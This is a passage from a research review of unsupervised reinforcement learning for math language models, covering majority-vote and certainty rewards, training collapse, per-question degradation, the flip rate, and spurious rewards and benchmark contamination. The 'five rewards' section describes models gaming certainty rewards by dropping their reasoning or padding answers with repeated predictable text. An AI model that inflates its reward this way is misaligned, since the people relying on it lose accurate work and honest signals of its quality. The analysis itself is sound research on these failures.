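He and colleagues tested set size separately by drawing random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 questions. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, for a total of 19,200 questions counting repeats. The model saw every question in the smallest set 600 times, and most of those in the largest set only once.

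Training was stable with up to 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds and found the same split, with no collapses at 32 questions and a collapse in every run at 512. Random subsets contain about the same proportion of hard questions on average, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain such a consistent result, and the number of different questions itself seems to matter.

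Ding's theory of question coupling predicts this result, although the experiment doesn't test the mechanism. Another explanation, from He and colleagues, is that a model trained on few questions makes small adjustments specific to each one instead of changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 questions had diverged from the original by 0.057, about half as much as the model trained on 512. This is consistent with their explanation, but also with the conjecture by Shafayat and colleagues that votes on a small set soon become unanimous.

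The experiment also suggests why training on SRT's easy subsets stayed stable. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a similar threshold, between 128 and 512 questions, reducing DAPO from 17,398 to 5,800 questions should not have prevented collapse, so the choice of easy questions would be the more likely reason. However, a threshold measured on one model may not hold for another.

Test-time training typically uses small sets of problems. He et al. found that training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 avoided collapse and improved scores on both those problems and AIME 2024. Shafayat et al. also saw no collapse when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and the model's reward and accuracy both soon levelled off.

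In another comparison, He et al. trained for one pass on each of four mathematics sets, with about 8,000, 17,000, 40,000 and 56,000 questions. Only the runs on the two largest sets showed a clear collapse. This comparison is less informative about the effect of size, because one pass takes about 125 steps on the smallest set and 875 on the largest, so the runs on larger sets also had much more time to collapse.

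Most of these results appear to rest on one run per setting, and chance decided the outcome of some of Ding's simulations. A difference of 40 steps between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. A real difference is more likely when one model collapses by step 40 and another survives to the end of training.

### Base models and fine-tuned models

To see how much the starting model matters, He and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models on DAPO with voted labels. In each pair, one was a base model, trained only to predict text, and the other had also been fine-tuned on example responses.

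The fine-tuned Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout, while that of the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell to almost zero by step 200. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and its fine-tuned version, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, improved at first and collapsed later. A reward accuracy near zero is a sign of complete collapse, in which all the rollouts agree and so get a reward of 1, but almost all of them are wrong.

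Fine-tuning did not always help. In a wider comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had general instruction training, reached almost perfect agreement with itself by step 180, as the base model did. The two stable Qwen2.5-generation models were the distilled one and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialized in mathematics. This suggests that skill at the kind of question used in training protects a model from collapse. In the Llama family, every version eventually collapsed, the base model first and the instruction-tuned one last.

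The larger model collapsed sooner in both comparisons of size. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and an 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. The larger models presumably had more accurate labels on the same questions, so label accuracy at the start cannot be the only factor. He et al. suggest that larger models respond more strongly to noisy rewards. With only two pairs, the result could also be due to chance or to a setting that suits smaller models better. The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about what would happen at the scale of the strongest current systems.

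### Collapse as a forecast

He and colleagues also propose using collapse to choose a base model for ordinary reinforcement learning. They define the *model collapse step* as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training on votes. If a model can train on its own votes for a long time, its confident answers presumably tend to be correct, and it may also benefit more from true labels.

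Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later generally improved more on AIME 2024 after DAPO training with true labels. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of how much a model could improve.

With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with true labels.

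Those seven values form two groups, one below 25 steps and one above 110. A strong correlation could come mostly from the gap between the groups, in which case the measure would separate poor candidates from good ones but not reliably rank the good ones. The gains were also measured on a benchmark of only 30 problems.

Locating the step as He and colleagues define it requires an answer key, because they define it by reward accuracy. They list the absence of ground-truth labels as an advantage of the method, but only the training works without them. Someone without an answer key would need a substitute, such as the point at which the model's own reward jumps towards 1, and would have to show that the substitute ranks models in the same way.

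### Five rewards and how they fail

He and colleagues compared voting with four certainty-based rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, and tuned the settings for each one separately:

| Reward | What it favours | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that most rollouts share | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the response as a whole | Very short answers |
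| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over the tokens | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |

The answers are short because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of about 0.35, and a 100-token response has about 0.00003. A model can raise this reward by leaving out its reasoning, whether or not the answer is right.

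Averaging entropy over the tokens removes that penalty on length, but it lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 100 tokens of repeated text, which it can predict almost perfectly, with an average entropy of 0.01, the average for the whole response falls to about 0.26 and the reward rises, although the mathematics has not changed.

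Voting avoids both problems because it compares only final answers. Voting and self-certainty lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through DAPO. Self-certainty averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's distribution over the next token, so it grows as the model's distribution becomes more peaked. Self-certainty was much less sensitive than the other rewards to the number of rollouts and the size of each update, but produced little improvement.

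Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, had earlier found the same rise and fall with three certainty-based rewards: self-certainty and the two kinds of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 7,500 MATH problems, with 128 problems per step and eight responses to each. Scores on MATH-500, the easier GSM8K and the harder AIME 2025 generally improved for fewer than 20 steps, about a third of one pass through the data. They then declined gradually and ended lower than before training. In some runs training broke down abruptly, with very large gradients and much shorter responses. At least with certainty-based rewards, then, scores can decline even when the training set is easier than DAPO.

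Again, a model specialized in mathematics was an exception. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout. Instruction-tuned models gained little. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' lower initial entropy, since a model that is already confident has less to gain from becoming more confident. To test this explanation, they also trained models whose parameters were weighted averages of a base model's and an instruction-tuned model's.

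He et al. object that entropy cannot predict which models will do well. Their base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones, yet collapsed sooner when trained on majority-vote labels. The two findings may be compatible, because high entropy can leave room for quick improvement in the first few steps without helping the model stay stable for hundreds more.

Much of that quick improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the early gains came from better instruction-following, while reasoning improved only slightly. Something similar may have happened in the voting experiments. In Wang and colleagues' results, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31% on MATH-500, below the 40% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Voting then raised its score to 76%. The larger model is unlikely to know less mathematics than a smaller one from the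 same family, so part of the increase probably came from learning to finish its answers in a form that the grading program could read.

The later decline did affect reasoning. After about 20 steps, Zhang and colleagues found more wrong answers even when they ignored formatting. The models also used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a correction or the start of a more detailed explanation. Models tend to be uncertain at these points, so a reward for certainty makes them less likely to use these words.

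## What happens to individual questions during training

A model's average score can rise even as it starts failing questions it used to get right. Suppose a model trains on 100 questions. On 60 of them, the share of correct rollouts rises from 70% to 100%. On another 20 it falls from 60% to zero, and on the last 20 it stays at zero. Average pass@1 rises from 54% to 60%, but the number of questions with a correct population majority drops from 80 to 60, so majority voting becomes less accurate. Researchers have to track each question separately to find such losses.

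### Solved, learned and degraded questions

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. They trained the models with TTRL on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, with 64 votes per question. The runs made 60 passes through the AIME sets and 30 through the other two. For each question, they compared the share of correct responses early in training, averaged over the first three checkpoints (saved versions of the model), with the share at the end, averaged over the last five. They then sorted the questions into six categories:

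| Category | Early accuracy on the question | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Already solved | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
| Marginally degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginally stable | 15% to 70% | Higher, or at most 15 points lower |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

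Across the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 44.5% of questions were already solved, 0.7% were learned and 21.6% were degraded, so degraded questions outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of TTRL's reported gains come from greater reliability on questions the model could already solve.

That ratio depends heavily on the thresholds. A question counts as learned only if it starts below 15% and gains at least 35 points, but it counts as degraded if it falls by more than 20 points. A question that improves from 20% to 100% counts as "marginally stable". The conditions also overlap, since a question that falls from 90% to 65% fits both "already solved" and "degraded".

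Most of the degraded questions come from one model on one benchmark. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of roughly 343 cases, or almost four in five. The next table leaves out the two marginal categories:

| Model and questions | Pass@1 before training | Already solved | Learned | Degraded | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 43.9% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 20.6% | 24.1% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 55.4% |
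| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 4.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 77.2% | 63.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 43.6% | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 6.4% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 76.7% |

Qwen3-4B lost very little. On MATH-500, it had already solved 74.4% of the questions; only 0.8% were degraded and 0.4% were learned. The AIME figures are coarse because each question in a 30-question set accounts for 3.3%.

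Lin and colleagues find the effect clearest when a model's initial pass@1 is between about 30% and 70%. Below that range, correct answers rarely come close to winning the vote, and above it, few questions have a close vote. But the range is only a rough guide. Llama and Qwen3-4B both started inside it on MATH-500, with very different results. Qwen2.5-7B started inside it on AMC, where 1.2% of questions were degraded, and above it on MATH-500, where 13.8% were. As with voting in a fixed model, accuracy on each question should be a better guide than average accuracy across the set.

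### A higher score with most questions degraded

Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though its performance degraded on more than half of the questions. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that the damage is not visible in the average.

The thresholds partly explain how both results can hold. A degraded question may have lost only 21 points and still have a correct majority, and an "always wrong" question may have risen from 0% to 49%. If every degraded question lost as little as possible and every other question gained as much as its category allows, average accuracy would rise by almost 8 points, just under the reported gain of 8.2.

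But the reported size of the changes rules this out. Llama's degraded questions lost 63 points on average, and its always-wrong questions did not improve. Weighting the average change in each category by its number of questions gives an overall fall of about 36 points, which would take the model from 43.9% to about 8%. Early training may have raised accuracy above 43.9% by the first checkpoints, but even with the highest early accuracy the thresholds permit, the final average would be only about 31%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 gives a fall of about 9 points, but its reported pass@1 rose from 77.2% to 81.0%.

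The categories and the pass@1 scores therefore probably come from different points in training, or from different ways of measuring accuracy. Llama may have reached 52.1% at an earlier checkpoint and then collapsed. This would explain why it ended with fewer solved questions on MATH-500 than on the harder AMC set. It would also fit the results of He and colleagues. Their Llama models all eventually collapsed, and their runs with another model stayed stable on 128 questions but collapsed on 512. MATH-500 has 500 questions, while AMC has only 83. If the Llama run did collapse, the average pass@1 at the end of training would have shown the damage.

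### How correct answers disappear

Lin and colleagues divide the loss of a correct answer into three phases. At first, either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one can win the vote, so the label can change from one step to the next. Then the wrong answer's share of responses grows each time it wins. Once that share passes about half, the label stops changing and the correct answer almost disappears. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*.

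On the MATH-500 questions that ended up degraded or always wrong for Llama, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. It made up 41.1% of responses while labels were changing often, but only 3.3% after they had settled. Questions that became degraded rarely returned to being solved. The window lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on AIME.

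The 58% figure suggests that the correct answer started in the lead on most degraded questions. These questions make up 60% of this group, so the correct answer would win close to 60% of the early votes if it won nearly all the votes on them and almost none on the always-wrong questions. The same conclusion follows from the definition of a degraded question, which requires at least half of the early responses to be correct. An answer with 60% of the probability wins a vote among 64 rollouts at least about 95% of the time, so training on that question alone should usually have strengthened it.

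On many questions, therefore, the correct answer must have lost its lead for some reason other than a few unlucky votes. Updates on other questions are a likely cause. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard questions makes a model worse at easier ones, and Ding's theory of question coupling describes one way this could happen.

The wrong answer seems to overtake the correct one quickly. Across the three models on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, the wrong answer already had at least half of the votes on about 70% of degraded questions during the early phase. At least half of the responses were correct at the first checkpoints, so the wrong answer must have taken the lead on most of these questions soon afterwards.

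Correct answers also disappeared in a larger Llama model. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 370 MATH-500 questions, using either voted or true labels, and then sampled 32 responses to each question. At least one response was correct on 67.0% of the questions after training on voted labels, compared with 91.6% after training on true labels. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed almost no such loss on the same questions, with 93.0% after voted labels and 93.2% after true ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the contrast between the Llama and Qwen models matches the one that Lin and colleagues found.

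Of the 118,400 rollouts in the Llama run, Shen and colleagues counted 27,737 that were wrong but rewarded and only 1,084 that were correct but unrewarded. Correct answers that lost the vote were thus less than 1% of all rollouts. This could be because most contests between a correct and a wrong answer ended early, or because such contests were uncommon in the first place.

### The flip rate as a warning signal

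The *flip rate* measures how often the pseudo-label changes. Lin and colleagues define it for question $i$ at step $t$ as

$$\text{FR}_i^t=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,s}\ne\hat y_i^{\,s-1}\big],$$

where $\hat y_i^{\,s}$ is the pseudo-label at step $s$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the label differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise. They set the window $W$ to five steps. If a question's last six labels were 72, 68, 72, 72, 70 and 70, the label changed three times out of five, for a flip rate of 0.6. For a whole batch, they use the share of questions whose label changed since the previous step. Neither version needs an answer key.

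In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate rose early in training and fell as the votes settled, before pass@1 visibly dropped. The three models' pass@1 curves stayed close together while the flip rate was high and separated only after it had fallen. The researchers therefore treat a falling flip rate as an early warning that the chance to save correct answers is ending.

A simple calculation shows what the flip rate can and can't reveal. Suppose only two answers ever win the vote on a question, and the correct one wins with probability $q$. If the model barely changes between two steps, the chance that the label flips is

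$$2q(1-q).$$

The result is 50% when $q$ is one half, and 18% whether the correct answer wins 90% of votes or only 10%. A high flip rate means the outcome is still undecided. A falling flip rate means one answer is taking over, but the rate falls the same way whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer from the start, the flip rate stays at zero and provides no warning.

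Lin and colleagues try to separate good outcomes from bad ones by recording whether a question's flip rate ever exceeded 0.3. Their proposed method, TTRL-Guard, applies more caution to questions that were once contested and have since settled. This should not affect most questions that the model solved from the start. But like agreement alone, it cannot show whether a contested question settled on the right answer.

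The paper pairs the flip rate with a *match rate*, which it defines in two ways. In the introduction, the match rate is label accuracy, the share of questions whose majority answer is correct. Measuring it requires an answer key, and a rise is an improvement. In the analysis and the method, the match rate is the share of responses that agree with the majority answer. This version can serve as a signal on unlabelled questions because it requires no key, but it rises just as readily when responses converge on a wrong answer as when they converge on the correct one.

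### Why chance matters early on

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied the takeover in a simpler setting. They trained three models to answer ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no reasoning. A question counted as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer, whether they had settled on a correct or an incorrect one. This supports the claim that recovery is rare.

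When two answers start close together, the votes in the first few groups of rollouts largely determine which one wins. Let $\zeta$ be the logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's. If training could change each answer without affecting the others, the runner-up would win with a probability of approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

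Here $\eta$ is the training step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise in the votes, and $\Phi^{c}(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. Early noise matters most, because every lead an answer gains makes its next win more likely. Cutting the step size to a quarter reduces a runner-up's chance of winning from 30% to about 15%, because more votes then influence the outcome before either answer has a large lead.

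In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of a third answer can also lower that of one of the two leading answers. The simple formula therefore predicted training outcomes poorly, and matched them only when Hwang and colleagues entered a step size 12 to 40 times the real one. A simulation that included these side effects did much better. Without using any training outcomes, it predicted which letter would win more accurately than a statistical model fitted to those outcomes.

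In the same experiments, the answer that led at the start lost on 17% of questions when the model trained on each question separately, and on 32% when it trained on sets of 64 together. The effect of training on questions together could be weaker in mathematics, where questions don't share a list of ten possible answers, but the result still supports the idea that many of Llama's correct majorities lost because of updates on other questions.

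### Twenty-five questions trained separately

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 questions, so that other questions could not influence the result. Each run lasted 100 epochs with eight rollouts per step. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, with no vote. After each epoch, they checked the model's *greedy* answer, the one produced by always picking the most probable next token.

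The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether or not it was correct.

Whether the greedy answer changed seemed to depend on which of the eight rollouts received the highest reward. On the two questions that improved, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct, even though the greedy answer was wrong. This can happen because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the response with the highest average log-probability. On the question that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong, and the greedy answer gradually became wrong.

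Both studies suggest that training a model on its own signals seldom teaches it to solve a question it was getting wrong. They differ on how often the training makes the model lose a correct answer. In one, the model lost a correct answer on one of the 25 separate questions, while in the other, Llama got worse on more than half of the MATH-500 questions.

Part of this difference comes from the measurements. A greedy answer is either right or wrong, while Lin and colleagues count a 20-point loss as degradation even when the correct answer is still the most frequent one. The models and rewards also differ, but the reward is probably not the whole explanation, because the majority answer never changed in the four single-question runs that He and colleagues did with voted rewards.

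Training on hundreds of questions together is a more likely reason for Llama's losses, given the results with 64 multiple-choice questions. But updates on other questions are not always harmful. Qwen3-4B also trained on all of MATH-500 at once and kept nearly all of its correct answers. He and colleagues found that training on one question could correct the answer to another. Researchers could separate the effect of the model from that of joint training by training Llama on the same questions both separately and together, with the same voted reward.

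## Why training can help although the labels are wrong

Some models have improved a great deal even though most of their majority-vote labels were wrong. The researchers who reported these gains argue that a wrong label can still give most rollouts the correct reward, and that confidence learned on one question can carry over to others. Critics doubt that the labels matter much, because some of the same models also improve with random rewards.

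### Gains on AIME 2024

Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to triple the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although only 37% of the first labels were correct and label accuracy rarely rose above 50% during training. On the same benchmark, TTRL at least doubled the scores of four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (from 4.6% to 10.0%), and raised Qwen3-8B's score from 26.9% to 46.7%. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority-vote labels worked almost as well as training it on the correct answers to the same questions. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of answers.

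Models that could solve almost none of the AIME problems gained little or nothing. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct went from 0.8% to 0%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct from 1.9% to 2.5%. Zuo and colleagues expect TTRL to fail when a model knows too little about the questions. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500:

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after (tokens) |
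|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

The gain shrank from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest. Unsuitable settings also caused failures. In two unsuccessful runs on AIME 2024, the model's entropy stayed high throughout training. Zuo and colleagues found that the sampling temperature and the number of passes through the questions mattered most, and that small, difficult sets needed more passes.

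### Correct rewards from a wrong label

Zuo and colleagues explain the gains on AIME 2024 with an effect they call "Lucky Hit". Even when the label is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0. The more widely the wrong answers are scattered, the more rollouts get the correct reward. At the start of training, the most common answer to an AIME question made up only 16.6% of the rollouts on average, and 92% of the rewards were correct. That share stayed above 75% throughout training.

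In an invented example, a model produces 64 rollouts for one question. Ten give the same wrong answer, which becomes the label, four are correct, and the other 50 are scattered across wrong answers with fewer votes. Only the first 14 rollouts get the wrong reward, so reward accuracy is 50/64, or 78%. GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages:

| Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Reward from a key | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from a key |
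|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that match the wrong label | 1 | 0 | +2.32 | −0.26 |
| 4 correct | 0 | 1 | −0.43 | +3.87 |
| 50 other errors | 0 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.26 |

The only rollouts with a positive advantage are the ten that match the wrong label. Although 78% of the rewards are correct, the correlation between the two columns of advantages, counting every rollout, is slightly negative. If a share $a$ of the rollouts matches the wrong label and a share $c$ is correct, the correlation is

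$$-\sqrt{\frac{a\,c}{(1-a)(1-c)}},$$

which is −0.11 here. It is negative whenever the label is wrong and at least one rollout is correct, because no rollout can match both answers.

Training on the majority vote correctly lowers the probability of the 50 scattered errors, but it gives the four correct rollouts the same negative advantage. Probability therefore moves from both groups to the wrong label, so correctly giving the scattered errors zero reward does not help the model solve this question.

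Reward accuracy can also be high just because the model is rarely right. If 4 of 64 rollouts are correct, giving all of them a reward of 0 would be 94% accurate, but every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 12.9% of AIME 2024 rollouts correctly before training, so a constant reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate, not far below the 92% from voting. Reward accuracy also falls if the wrong answer becomes more common. Once 60 of the 64 rollouts match the wrong label, at most 6% of the rewards are correct.

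A better measure is the share of positive rewards that go to correct rollouts, and TTRL does fairly well on it. If the initial AIME 2024 figures all describe the same rollouts, 16.6% of the rollouts got a reward of 1, including at most 8% that got it by mistake. At least half of the positive rewards were therefore correct, although only 37% of the labels were. The proportion was higher for rewards because correct majority answers made up at least 23% of the rollouts on their questions on average, compared with at most 13% for wrong ones. TTRL therefore had a useful signal on AIME 2024, but it came from the questions with correct labels.

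### Training on wrong majorities

He et al. tested whether a model can improve by training on questions whose majority-vote labels are wrong. They sampled 64 responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to each question in DAPO and selected 32 questions on which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. They then trained the model on these questions, with eight rollouts per question.

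At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 votes matched the correct answer. After step 100 none did, and the self-consistency reward was approaching its maximum. Even so, the model did not collapse, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. "Lucky Hit" explains this result poorly, because with majorities above 40%, at most about 60% of the rewards could be correct at the start, and almost none once the rollouts agreed on wrong answers.

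In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model on six MATH-500 questions, one at a time, with the certainty-based reward from their runs on 25 separate questions. The highest-reward rollout was usually wrong, but after training, the model's greedy answers to two other questions had changed from wrong to right.

However, these two test questions were the two that the model had learned to answer in those 25 runs, so He and colleagues already knew that sharpening could correct both answers. The experiment shows that training on a wrong answer to one question can correct the model's answer to another, but not how often this happens.

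He et al. conclude that sharpening carries over between questions, and that it helps wherever the model's confidence agrees with correctness. Suppose training on an unrelated question makes the model more confident everywhere, squaring the probability of every answer and rescaling so they sum to 1. On a test question where the correct answer has 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each, the correct answer rises to 57%. On another, where a wrong answer has 40% and the correct answer is one of three with 20% each, the correct answer falls from 20% to 14%. Average pass@1 rises from 30% to about 36%, whether or not the training label was correct.

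They attribute the absence of collapse to the small size of the set, which moves the model only slightly from its starting point.

Sharpening the original answers can raise pass@1 only to about the accuracy of the original majority vote, but TTRL raised it further. In results reported by He and colleagues, a majority vote among 1,024 rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before TTRL was right on 50.8% of questions, while a single rollout after TTRL was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. They describe the benchmark as AIME 2024, but both scores after training match those Zuo and colleagues give for AMC, so the benchmark was probably AMC.

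He and colleagues take this as evidence that TTRL made the models better at mathematics. The labels may have improved during training as the models learned from questions they could already answer. Alternatively, the untrained models may have performed below their real ability, in which case even a vote among 1,024 rollouts would underestimate what they could do.

### Finishing with a readable answer

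The results by difficulty level suggest that they did. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was less accurate on the easiest MATH-500 problems than on those of level 4. Its responses to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. Many responses probably rambled or reached the limit before giving an answer that the grading program could read, since the model is unlikely to know less about easy mathematics than about hard mathematics.

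A wrong label can correct this problem as well as a correct one can. A response without a readable answer can't match any label, so it always gets 0, and every rollout that gets 1 has finished with an answer. This fits the sharp fall in response length after training, and Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that most of the early gains from certainty-based rewards came from better instruction-following.

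Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, measured how the prompt affects Qwen2.5 base models. The official chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, greatly lowered the models' accuracy on MATH-500, presumably because base models have little experience with it. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score it already had without the template.

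Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracy scores in several reinforcement learning papers with those from official releases and standardized evaluations, and found discrepancies. They argue that if training really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained version prompted with a few solved examples, since adding examples requires no training.

### Random and incorrect rewards

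Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, asked how much of the improvement depends on the reward at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five different rewards and measured the change in its MATH-500 accuracy:

| A response gets a reward of 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
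| It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, they trained only on questions where the vote was wrong, much as He and colleagues later did on a small scale. The model's gain was only three points smaller than with ordinary voted labels. The gain from the coin toss means that most of the improvement required no information about the answers. Rewarding the required format produced about half as much gain as true labels did, so formatting could explain much of the improvement but probably not all of it.

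Rewards decided by coin toss do not favour any response on average, so it is surprising that they can teach a model anything. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each token. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's starting probability in either direction. If a token starts at 50%, the update stops raising its probability once it passes 60%. A token that starts at 85% would have to pass 102%, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies to it. Random updates can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do.

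One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is writing Python code as part of a solution without running it. Before training, about 65% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share containing code above 90%. If responses with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, the rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points to the score, and code in every response would have added less than 12. The habit therefore does not fully account for the gain of 21.4 points.

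Shao and colleagues repeated the experiments on other models. Random and incorrect rewards mostly did nothing for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. They also ran TTRL on ten models, and it worked on Qwen but often produced no gain elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zuo and colleagues, who raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. The results may differ because the two groups measured the score at different points in training. Other researchers have seen Llama models improve under voted rewards and then collapse.

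### Test questions seen in pretraining

A model may also have seen the test questions and their solutions in its earlier training data. Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, 42.2% of AMC problems and 20.0% of AIME 2024 problems. It did this for no problems from AIME 2025 or a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8% of MATH-500 problems and none from AMC or AIME 2024.

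Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often without enough information to work out the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore propose that spurious rewards help Qwen retrieve memorized solutions. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which is newer than all their models, the rewards other than true labels changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

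Qwen2.5 had partly memorized all three mathematics benchmarks used in the main TTRL experiments. Wu and colleagues report similar memorization in the Qwen3 family, which He and colleagues used for the 32-question experiment. But memorization is a less convincing explanation for the 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues found with Llama on MATH-500, since Llama could complete very few of those problems.

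To test spurious rewards on questions that no model could have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of each length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, its score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and wrong majority labels produced at most small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and those gains faded on the 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing correct ones quickly ruined performance.

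The arithmetic result is the strongest evidence that wrong labels do not teach new mathematics, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500, because the arithmetic test also changed the kind of problem. Writing code without running it is unlikely to help much with long decimal calculations. The model was also much less certain of its tokens on those problems, so there were fewer confident correct answers for sharpening to strengthen. Finally, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, which provides more guidance than a reward of 0 or 1.

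### Replies to the contamination argument

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also produced gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math models, in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model. They conclude that contamination cannot be the whole explanation. They also calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model more confident, but greater confidence alone does not guarantee better answers.

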